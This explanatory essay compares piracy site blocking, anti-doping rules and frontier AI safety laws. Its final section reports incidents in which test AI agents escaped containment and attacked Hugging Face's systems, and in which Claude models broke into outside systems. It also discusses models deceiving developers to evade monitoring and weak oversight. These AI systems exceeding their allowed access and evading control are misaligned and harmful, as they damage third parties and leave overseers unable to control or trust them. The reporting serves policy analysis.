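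A legal substitute is not enough on its own to stop piracy, at least in the short run. *The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy* reports an experiment in which a telecommunications company gave a free bundle of films and television programmes for 45 days to randomly chosen households that had previously used BitTorrent, the main system for sharing files through torrent sites. Their downloads fell by only 4.2%, and they were no less likely to use BitTorrent. The bundle was free, so price can't explain why they continued. It may not have included what they wanted to watch.

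Over a longer period, film and music piracy has fallen a great deal. Marcus and colleagues cite European Union figures in which monthly visits to pirate sites per internet user fell from 2.6 in January 2017 to 0.9 at the end of 2023 for films, and from 2.6 to 0.6 for music. They attribute the decline mainly to legal services that offer more and cost less. That is plausible, but governments were also blocking sites during those years, and the figures have no comparison group to separate the two causes. The figures also miss most piracy through apps and television boxes, which is common in sport. Marcus and colleagues mention 2026 press reports that illegal streams of sports events in Britain had more than doubled in three years.

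### Results from other countries

Researchers have repeated the British study in India and Brazil. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reports that visits to legal sites rose by 8.1% after India blocked 380 sites in 2019, by 3.1% after it blocked 173 more in 2020, and by 5.2% after Brazil blocked 174 in 2021. Visits to unblocked pirate sites increased significantly in Brazil but not in India.

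These percentages are averages that include people who had never used the blocked sites, so their similarity to the British figures is misleading. Among people who had used the sites, legal use rose by 48.3% and 53.6% in India and 9.1% in Brazil. Comparing these figures with the 7% to 12% in Britain suggests that the effect varies widely between countries.

*Controlling digital piracy via domain name system blocks* (Reis, Godinho de Matos and Ferreira, 2024) used a telecommunications provider's help to study a system that blocks sites in batches without going to court. Internet traffic, the study's indirect measure of piracy, fell significantly. Households watched slightly more television but did not significantly increase their use of the other legal services in the study. Some people may have responded to the blocks by watching less overall, which would reduce piracy without making rights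 holders much money.

Nobody knows how long the gains last. The British study followed users for only three months after each round of blocks, and the Indian and Brazilian research also covered just a few months. Danaher told TorrentFreak that longer studies are difficult because so few people remain in the tracking panels. An older Dutch study of the Pirate Bay block found no lasting reduction in the number of people who downloaded illegally, and noted that the effects of legal action against file sharing often fade after about six months.

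### Wrongful blocking

A football broadcast loses most of its value when the match ends, so blocking a pirate site for two hours can be useful even if the site has moved by the next morning. But having to block it during the match leaves little time for checks. Under Italy's Piracy Shield system, which started in early 2024, internet providers have 30 minutes to block any domain name or IP address that an authorised rights holder reports. Neither the regulator nor the provider reviews the report first.

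Thousands of websites can share one IP address. In February 2024 a block on a single address belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers other companies' websites, made more than 40,000 sites unreachable from Italy. That October a rights holder reported a domain name that Google uses to run its services, and people in Italy lost access to Google Drive and YouTube for several hours.

Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, in *90th Minute*, used a leaked list of blocks to look for less obvious mistakes. In June 2025 they found that the blocks still affected 510 working websites unrelated to streaming, including those of a car mechanic and a nunnery. 131 IP addresses accounted for 508 of these sites. The real number of sites is probably higher, since they could not check the whole internet. On average, blocks affected unrelated sites for about 320 days. The regulator doesn't publish its list,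 so a business may never find out why it has lost its Italian customers.

Many pirate sites moved to new IP addresses. Of 6,630 blocked domain names that Sommese and colleagues tracked, 4,039 later used at least one address that was not on the blocklist. TorrentFreak's *‘Piracy Shield’ Fails to Convert Pirates to Paying Subscribers, Data Suggest* reports that the system had not increased viewing of legal services such as DAZN, which shows Italian football. The system may still have reduced piracy, according to a traffic analysis described in TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests*. Sommese and colleagues recommend that rights holders pursue the streamers directly, since 77% of the blocked IP addresses were in the EU, where courts can reach the companies that host them.

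Blocking orders can also drive away useful services. In March 2025 a Belgian court let DAZN add sites to a blocklist without further review, and threatened fines of €100,000 a day for companies that did not comply. OpenDNS, which looks up domain names and protects users from dangerous sites, left Belgium the next month. It returned in July, after the authorities suspended enforcement.

British courts have been more careful. They require technical evidence that a block will not affect legitimate sites more than necessary, and their orders usually expire after two years. Marcus and colleagues found no significant cases of wrongful blocking reported to the British courts, although the owner of a small site might not realise that it had been blocked. Better procedures can probably prevent much of the damage seen in Italy, but they take time that rights holders don't have during a live match.

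### Who pays for the research

Organisations on both sides of the debate fund research on blocking. The Motion Picture Association, which represents large film studios and campaigns for blocking, has given several million dollars since 2012 to the Carnegie Mellon University centre behind the British, Indian and Brazilian studies. Danaher says the centre guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds. The centre has published results the studios would not have wanted, including the failure of the Pirate Bay block and the increase in visits to other pirate sites in Brazil. The British study passed peer review.

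Marcus and colleagues are much more critical of blocking, but Nord Security, which sells VPNs, requested and supported their study. The company has a direct interest in the outcome. In May 2025 a Paris court ordered its NordVPN service and four others to block 203 sports piracy domains, the first time a French court had applied such an order to VPN providers.

Campaigners often use evidence weaker than the academic studies. A 2024 report by the company IP House, summarised in a release on PR Newswire, concluded that blocking works without causing technical problems. The Italian incidents contradict the claim about technical problems. The report also cited an 89% fall in British traffic to blocked sites, which shows that the blocks kept people off those sites. The Pirate Bay block did that too, but it did not increase legal use.

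Critics of blocking also cite weak evidence. An Italian study that TorrentFreak describes followed pirate sites when they changed domain names, and found that most of them got more visitors from search engines after a block. Following the sites to their new domains was the right method, but search traffic could rise even if total visits fall, because people whose bookmarks no longer work may have to search for a site.

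### When the law does not bind the provider

American rights holders have also sued internet providers for damages over their customers' piracy. Sony and other music companies accused Cox Communications of knowingly keeping customers who repeatedly pirated music. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), the companies relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court rejected one of the two grounds for liability and ordered the damages recalculated.

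On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the other ground. Even a provider that knows about its customers' piracy is now liable for contributing to it only if the provider encouraged the piracy or offered a service designed for it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains.

Cox could disconnect customers, and the music companies pointed out that it did so when customers failed to pay. An internet provider can therefore act as a chokepoint even if the law gives it little reason to. A bill that Representative Zoe Lofgren introduced in January 2025 would give large providers a reason by letting American courts order them to block foreign piracy sites.

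## Anti-doping rules in sport

Someone who loses access to one pirate website can switch to another, but an athlete who wants an Olympic medal has to stay in the sport. Most athletes who dope (use banned drugs or methods to improve their performance) therefore compete alongside everyone else and hide it. Sports authorities can reach every competitor, but they often can't tell who is cheating.

### How the rules work

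Governments and the Olympic movement set up the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 1999. Its World Anti-Doping Code has applied since 2004, and a new version takes effect in January 2027. Olympic sports federations and national anti-doping agencies sign the Code and enforce the same list of banned substances and methods. The main North American professional leagues have their own rules instead.

Testing only at competitions would miss much doping. Steroids help athletes train harder, and EPO, a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells, improves endurance for weeks. Both can leave the body before a race. Testers therefore also arrive unannounced at homes and training camps. Top athletes must name an hour each day when testers can find them, and three failures in a year count as a violation. The International Testing Agency, which runs tests for many federations, collected 44,400 samples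 in 2024, 54.6% of them outside competitions (ITA, 2025).

The World Anti-Doping Code uses strict liability: athletes are responsible for any banned substance in their samples, however it got there. Intent affects only the penalty, which is usually a four-year ban for deliberate use of a drug such as EPO. Without this rule, almost any athlete who tested positive could blame a contaminated supplement, but the rule also means that an athlete who really did take one can lose a medal.

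A laboratory can find a drug only while traces of it remain, so testers also use the Athlete Biological Passport to look for the drug's effects. As *Ten years of collecting hematological athlete biological passport samples* explains, software calculates a normal range for each athlete from the athlete's own earlier results and data from other people. Suppose a runner's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, has always been between 14.0 and 14.8 grams per decilitre. A reading of 16.2 would be ordinary for many men but suspicious for this runner, and experts would review it. The passport also includes the share of young red blood cells, which rises when someone takes EPO and falls after a blood transfusion.

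*Application of the Athlete's Performance Passport for Doping Control* reports that sports authorities had by then punished more than 100 athletes on the evidence of their biological passports. The passports also helped testers choose whom to test for EPO, which led to more positive results.

### Why few samples fail

Laboratories analysed 288,865 samples in 2023, and 0.80% tested positive, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. WADA's *2021 Anti-Doping Testing Figures* (2023) gives 0.97% for 2019 and 0.67% for 2020. These are shares of samples rather than athletes, and one athlete may give many samples. Some positive results come from medicines that the athlete had permission to take.

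Doping can be common even when few samples fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of athletes dope and that each sample from a doper has a 4% chance of failing. Then 0.8% of all samples fail (0.2 × 0.04). A doper who gives ten samples a year has a 34% chance of being caught that year, and an 80% chance over four years. Careful dopers face less risk, because they learn how quickly each drug clears and time their doses accordingly.

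The failure rate can also fall either because athletes dope less or because testers pick the wrong people. In India, 260 of 7,113 samples tested positive in 2024, or 3.7%, according to Dawn's *WADA names India worst doping offender for third straight year* (2025). In 2025, 110 of 7,068 had tested positive by mid-December, or 1.6%. Either reason could explain the drop. These statistics leave out some of the effects of testing. At India's University Games in 2025, only one athlete reportedly turned up for some events after the others fled from the testers.

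### Asking athletes without exposing them

Researchers working for WADA surveyed 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the multi-sport Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), by Rolf Ulrich and colleagues, estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year.

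The survey kept researchers from knowing which of two questions each athlete was answering. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) give its wording in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If that person was born between the 1st and 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether the birthday fell in the first half of the year. If not, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. A "yes" could therefore mean either that the athlete had doped or that the other person's birthday fell in the first half of the year.

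The researchers could still estimate the total. About two-thirds of athletes got the doping question, and one-third got the birthday question, to which half should answer "yes". The birthdays alone produce "yes" answers from about 16.7% of all athletes. If 45% answer "yes" altogether, the remaining 28.3% must come from the two-thirds who got the doping question:

(0.45 − 0.167) / 0.667 = 42.5%

Athletes who dope may lie, which would make the estimate too low. Others may misread the instructions or answer at random, which pushes the estimate towards 50%. If 10% of athletes had doped and 30% of all respondents answered at random, the formula would give 22%. But random answers alone are unlikely to explain the World Championships result, because about 84% of the athletes would have had to answer at random to turn a true 10% into 43.6%. Random answers alone could not produce 57.1%. Athletes who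 counted permitted medicines as doping could have raised either figure.

*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) analysed a different survey from the same two events. Petróczi had also worked on the original study. Athletes read four statements about birthdays and one about doping, counted how many were true, and reported only the total. The estimated share who had doped was 21.2% at the World Championships and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games. An estimated 32% of respondents at the World Championships had not followed the instructions.

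Estimates from the counting method depend on how researchers correct for undercounting. Each of the four birthday statements is true about half the time, so these statements alone should add an average of two to the total. Athletes at the World Championships reported an average total of about 1.8, so they must have undercounted, on purpose or by accident. At the Pan-Arab Games, the correction that fitted the answers best implied that nobody had doped. Petróczi and colleagues thought this unlikely and used the one that fitted second best.

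Ulrich and colleagues point to a control question about dietary supplements. The counting method implied that 8.6% of athletes at the Pan-Arab Games used them, while the original method gave 70%, in line with other research. The researchers then reanalysed the counting survey, assuming that athletes had lost track of some true statements, and got much higher estimates of doping.

| Measure | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
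|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Original survey (95% confidence interval) | 43.6% (39.4–47.9%) | 57.1% (52.4–61.8%) |
| Original survey, lowest plausible figure according to Ulrich and colleagues | 30% | 45% |
| Counting survey (95% confidence interval) | 21.2% (9.7–32.7%) | 10.6% (1.8–19.4%) |
| Counting survey, reanalysed by Ulrich and colleagues | At least 36.7% | At least 39.9% |

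The test results come from the University of Tübingen, where Ulrich works. The supplement question is a good reason to distrust the lowest estimates, but it doesn't prove the highest are right. Even the lowest estimate is about three times the share of tests that were positive.

The results are also old and come from two events. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies that used methods of this kind. It estimated that 14.1% of competitive athletes in multi-sport samples had doped in the past year and 22.6% had ever doped. Most of the studies were European, and many included athletes well below international level, who may have had less reason to dope. In the studies that checked, an average of 29% of respondents had not followed the survey instructions.

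### Limits on how much athletes can take

Anti-doping rules can reduce harm without reducing the number of dopers. In the 1990s many professional cyclists used EPO, which laboratories could not yet detect. From 1997, cycling's governing body barred men from racing for about two weeks if red cells made up more than 50% of their blood. Exceeding the limit did not prove doping, but the rule gave riders who used EPO a reason to use less of it. This also protected their health, because very thick blood can clot.

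Suppose that 100 riders raised their red cell level from 43% to 58% before a 50% limit was introduced, and 150 riders raised theirs from 43% to 49% afterward. The rule would look like a failure if judged by the number of dopers, which rose by half, but the total increase in red cell levels fell from 1,500 percentage points to 900. The rule would still be unfair, because a rider with a natural level of 40% could gain ten points from EPO, while a rider with a natural level of 48% could gain only two.

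Cycling began using a urine test for EPO in 2001. Extreme counts of young red blood cells then became rarer in riders' samples, and rarer still after the sport introduced the biological passport in 2008. Smaller doses would explain this, but so would other changes. Riders could dilute their blood with salt water before a test, and testers changed whom they tested and when. Some riders also switched methods. According to the US Anti-Doping Agency's 2012 case against Lance Armstrong, his team turned to blood transfusions and injected EPO into veins so that it would clear faster.

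Athletes may still be able to take large amounts of banned drugs undetected. In a 2011 experiment, Michael Ashenden and colleagues gave ten volunteers small doses of EPO for up to 12 weeks. The volunteers' total haemoglobin rose by about 10%, and the passport software flagged none of them. Kinsella (2026), in *Doping has not disappeared from the peloton*, reports that the Movement for Credible Cycling, a campaign group within the sport, called on cycling to "face reality" about doping after comments by the champion Tadej Pogačar.

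### Blood doping after the passport

Athletics adopted the athlete biological passport in 2011. *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* (Faiss, Saugy and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the passport reduced blood doping, using a total of 3,683 blood samples collected from all athletes at the 2011 and 2013 World Championships. It estimated that 18% of endurance athletes were blood doping in 2011 and 15% in 2013. The difference was not statistically significant, and the paper concluded that the results did not support the expected decline.

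The results do not rule out a useful effect either. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts the change between a fall of eight percentage points and a rise of two. The passport was already in use in 2011, so some athletes may have become more careful before the first samples were taken. However, an earlier estimate, based on the same kind of blood score in samples from 2001 to 2009, was only about 14%, so there is little sign of a large fall from the years before the passport.

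Faiss and colleagues' method for estimating how many athletes dope does not clearly separate the number of dopers from the size of their doses. They combined seven blood measurements into one score for each athlete. They then compared the spread of scores with the spread expected if nobody doped and the spread expected if everybody took small doses of EPO. If the actual spread lay a fifth of the way from the first to the second, they estimated that 20% of athletes doped. The estimate would be roughly the same if 20 athletes in 100 took those doses or if 40 took doses with half the effect. A fall in the estimate could therefore mean fewer dopers, smaller doses or both.

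The average also hides large changes in individual countries, which the study does not name. One country's estimate fell from 74% to 9% and another's from 89% to 25%, while a third's rose from 0% to 27%. Each country had fewer than 35 endurance athletes at either event, so these figures are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain the two falls. The passport may have worked where national authorities or coaches took it seriously. The 2013 results are also open to doubt because the Moscow laboratory that analysed the samples was then hiding positive drug tests for the Russian government, though there is no evidence that it altered these blood counts.

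### Women's results since the 1980s

Steroids probably improve women's performances more than men's, because women naturally have much less testosterone. If out-of-competition testing reduced steroid use, women's results in strength events should have fallen the most. The women's shot put record of 22.63 metres dates from 1987, shortly before athletics expanded this kind of testing. The winner at the 2024 Olympics threw 20.00 metres. The women's discus record, set in 1988, is 76.80 metres, and the 2024 Olympic winner threw 69.50 metres.

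*Sex differences in elite track and field performances*, by Collantes, Senefeld and colleagues, examined the 100 best athletes in several events. The women's records all dated from the 1980s, while men's records continued to improve. Better training and equipment should have helped both sexes, so steroids are a plausible explanation for the difference. *Performance Profiling* points out that a new test can lower athletic performance because athletes avoid the drugs it detects.

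In Collantes and colleagues' data, countries with state doping programmes were over-represented among the best performers before 1990. East Germany ceased to exist in 1990 and the Soviet Union in 1991, and their female athletes lost state funding, coaches and talent scouts, as well as doctors who supplied steroids. This happened so soon after testing expanded that it is impossible to tell from the throwing results how much of their decline was due to testing and how much to the collapse of these states.

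*The effect of doping, anti-doping measures, and sociological factors* found that the number of best-ever women's 100-metre times fell after out-of-competition testing began, and again after the athlete biological passport started to track steroids in 2014. It also cites a study in which weightlifters' results were worse in 2016–2022, when laboratories could detect steroids for longer, than in 2009–2015. Other changes may also have affected these results. Athletics suspended Russia in 2015, and weightlifting suspended several of its strongest countries and changed its weight classes.

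*Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, a survey, found no more doping in sports that the US Anti-Doping Agency considers high-risk than in others. Athletes in high-risk sports usually face the most tests, which may have offset the greater temptation to dope. They may also have been less willing to admit doping because they were under closer scrutiny.

### Russia's state programme

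Anti-doping rules depend on national agencies and laboratories that want to catch cheats. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, investigated Russia for the World Anti-Doping Agency. He reported in 2016 that more than 1,000 Russian athletes in over 30 sports had taken part in or benefited from a scheme to hide doping between 2011 and 2015. When the Moscow laboratory found a banned drug, its staff informed the sports ministry, which decided whether to protect the athlete. McLaren found that the laboratory had withheld at least 312 positive results.

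At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, foreign experts were working in the laboratory, so its staff could not simply report false results. At night, the staff passed protected athletes' samples through a hole in the wall to a room next door. Security service officers had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof bottles, and the staff replaced the urine with clean urine the athletes had provided months earlier.

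Russia had signed up to the rules, and WADA had accredited its laboratory. Routine testing could not expose the scheme, because the people running the tests were part of it. Insiders exposed it by talking to journalists. Vitaly Stepanov, a former employee of Russia's anti-doping agency, and the runner Yuliya Stepanova spoke to German television in 2014. Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run the Moscow laboratory, described the Sochi operation to the *New York Times* in 2016.

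The penalties varied greatly between sports. Athletics suspended Russia from 2015 to 2023 and let only one Russian compete at the 2016 Olympics. The International Olympic Committee banned Russia's team from the 2018 Winter Games but invited 168 Russians to compete without their flag. It also punished 43 athletes over Sochi, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 of them for lack of evidence. In 2019 WADA found that someone had altered the Moscow laboratory's data before Russia handed it over, and imposed a four-year ban, which the court halved. At the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, Russian athletes won 71 medals under the initials of their Olympic committee.

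For many Russian athletes, the penalty for the state's cheating was therefore having to compete without their flag and anthem. A complete ban would have punished Russia more severely, but it would also have excluded athletes who had never doped. Proving individual guilt was fairer but required records that the Russian authorities controlled.

WADA has since tried to reduce host countries' influence. In June 2026 a working group recommended that the host's anti-doping agency should not choose which athletes to test or manage the results at major events, according to Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026). The Olympics already work this way. It is just as important that auditors be independent of the AI company they examine. WADA still relies on governments for money. *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reports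 that the United States has left $11.4 million in dues unpaid since 2023, and that WADA's risk committee considers finances the agency's biggest risk.

### The Enhanced Games

The Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas in May 2026, let athletes use drugs that the Code bans. According to *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement*, its promoters cite high estimates of doping to suggest that many athletes already take such drugs in secret. Their solution was a separate competition where athletes could take them openly under medical supervision.

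The organisers wanted world records. In a trial they staged in February 2025, the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev swam 50 metres freestyle in 20.89 seconds, 0.02 seconds faster than the official record at the time. He had taken banned drugs, but he also wore a swimsuit banned in official competitions, so it is unclear how much the drugs helped.

Money was another attraction, as every swimmer in Las Vegas was due to be paid, according to *Enhanced Games Announces Swimming Events and Prize Money Format* (Folsom, 2026). One of them, the American Olympic champion Hunter Armstrong, competed without drugs. In *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games* (Stewart, 2026), he says that eight national team members, including world champions and Olympic gold medallists, asked how to enter the next Games. Blacker (2026), in *Behind All The Narcissism And Histrionics*, calls the event "ostentatiously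 hollow" and argues that it was not really about sport.

Leaving openly harms honest competitors less than hidden doping does, because someone who dopes in Las Vegas does not take an Olympic medal from anyone. Swimmers who leave may not be able to return, because in 2025 World Aquatics, which governs swimming, adopted a rule that lets it exclude people who take part in events that permit doping. The eight swimmers' interest suggests that enough money could still draw away athletes whom the Code now binds, including some who do not want to take drugs.

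### The pressure on honest athletes

Athletes may dope because they believe their rivals do. Suppose two equally good runners compete for a prize worth 100. Each wins half the time if both are clean or both dope, but a runner who dopes alone wins 90% of the time. A runner who dopes loses the equivalent of 20 in money and damage to health.

Doping raises a runner's expected winnings from 50 to 90 if the rival is clean and from 10 to 50 if the rival dopes. Either way the runner gains 40 for a cost of 20, so both dope. Each then expects to net 30, which is half the prize minus the cost, instead of the 50 they would expect if both stayed clean. An enforced ban would make both better off.

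Tests can deter doping by adding an expected penalty of more than 20, such as a 10% chance of a ban that costs the athlete more than 200. Tests can also work by limiting the dose. If the largest undetectable dose raises a runner's chance of beating a clean rival only to 60%, doping gains the runner just 10, so neither runner would dope even if that dose cost only 12.

In real sport, the remaining advantage may be worth more than this. Olympic finalists often finish within 1% of each other, so even a small dose can decide who wins. Still, a smaller advantage gives a clean athlete with more talent a better chance of winning and gives rivals less reason to copy the cheats. Each athlete who stops doping also reduces the pressure on others to dope, so leakage from an effective test could be below 0.

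Athletes who think that half their rivals dope may feel they have no choice but to dope too, even if the true share is 14%. They have no better figures than researchers do, and *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research* warns that people can pick whichever survey estimate suits their argument.

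## Safety laws for the largest AI developers

AI companies can each end up taking risks because they expect their rivals to. A rule that binds all the serious competitors could relieve that pressure. California's safety law for the largest developers took effect in January 2026, the European Union gained the power to enforce its own rules that August, and New York's law starts in January 2027.

### Who must obey, and what they must do

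The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or has started to. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

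Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. Normally every three months, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger.

The company decides most of what its framework contains. It can later weaken its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

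New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed extensive amendments in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), they also let the state's financial regulator write further rules. The requirements could therefore grow without a new law.

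The EU's AI Act sets some duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those that pose a "systemic risk". The EU presumes such a risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington research organisation, found that the EU rules cover more models and a wider range of harms than any American state law.

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

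| Rule | Who it binds | Main duties | Highest penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
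| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, mainly those above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Companies that volunteered | Form a safety team, hire an outside auditor | None | Deadlines on 31 December and 31 January |

The penalties differ greatly. A hypothetical company with $20 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $600 million under the EU's rules, but a single violation of SB 53 could cost it $1 million.

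Many people who could cause harm with AI fall outside all of these rules. A hobbyist or criminal who downloads and modifies somebody else's model has used far fewer than 10^26 operations. A foreign developer with no business in California or Europe faces little risk of enforcement from either. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing would only have to give California basic information about its models and report critical incidents. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies may later pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more laws.

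### Accidents inside the companies

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were apparently trying to gain an advantage in the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

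*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents.

The companies trained the models, designed the tests and ran the computers in these incidents, and no criminals were involved. If a rule had made OpenAI isolate its tests properly, no fraud ring would have run the same tests in its place. The objection that criminals ignore the law hardly applies to accidents during development, because developers bound by the law cause nearly all the harm and regulating them would shift little of it to people who ignore the law.

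In the notation for volume harms, c is then close to 1 and L is close to 0, so the result depends almost entirely on e, the fraction of the companies' harm that the rule removes. If c is 0.95 and L is 0.05, a rule that prevents half of the companies' accidents reduces the total by 45%, while one that barely changes their conduct and prevents 2% of accidents reduces it by 1.8%.

Partial compliance also does less damage here than with terrorists. Suppose that six companies each have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe by accident, which makes the combined risk 5.9%. If all six halve their own risk, the total falls to 3.0%. If one refuses, it falls to 3.5%. The refusal matters more if that company is also the most careless. If its risk is 5%, the total starts at 9.7% and falls only to 7.4% when the other five halve theirs.

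The same laws also cover some deliberate misuse, such as a customer asking a model for expert help with a biological weapon. Leakage may be much higher in those cases, because the customer can switch to an open-weight model once one is equally capable.

### How the laws applied to the break-ins

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception demonstrably increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

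Late amendments narrowed the definition by limiting some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. An emergency office that hears only about injuries can't learn much from near misses, which are far more common and could have warned it.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. The bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An audit might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment.

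California instead relied on older laws when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and broke its own internal policies. If those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, breaking them could also violate SB 53.

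California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organisations it has sued. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, which could hurt the company more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

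The EU has been slower, although its law is stronger. The European Commission's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. Formal investigations could begin in December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

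Any fine may depend on whether the AI Act applies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about this. The Act exempts some research and testing done before a product goes on the market, and the models broke into other companies' systems during tests. If the exemption applies, the EU can regulate the finished model but not the stage of development when these accidents happened.

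### Whether anyone can check

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this problem. The state has no systematic way to verify that a company follows its framework, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

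SB 53 gives whistleblowers special protection only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Even when the law requires a company to report incidents, it can't report one it doesn't know about. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

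Companies can also know more than they publish. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta's office obtained the larger number after opening an investigation and serving a subpoena on 30 September. The complaint still accuses OpenAI of withholding details about the undisclosed incidents.

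Outside researchers have learned more than regulators, but on terms the companies set. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another nonprofit. OpenAI let them examine 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. They agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well the company had responded, the questions a regulator would most want answered.

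METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives a better idea of what an outside check can achieve. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

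The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its published documents, as SB 53 expects the public to do, would therefore have been too optimistic.

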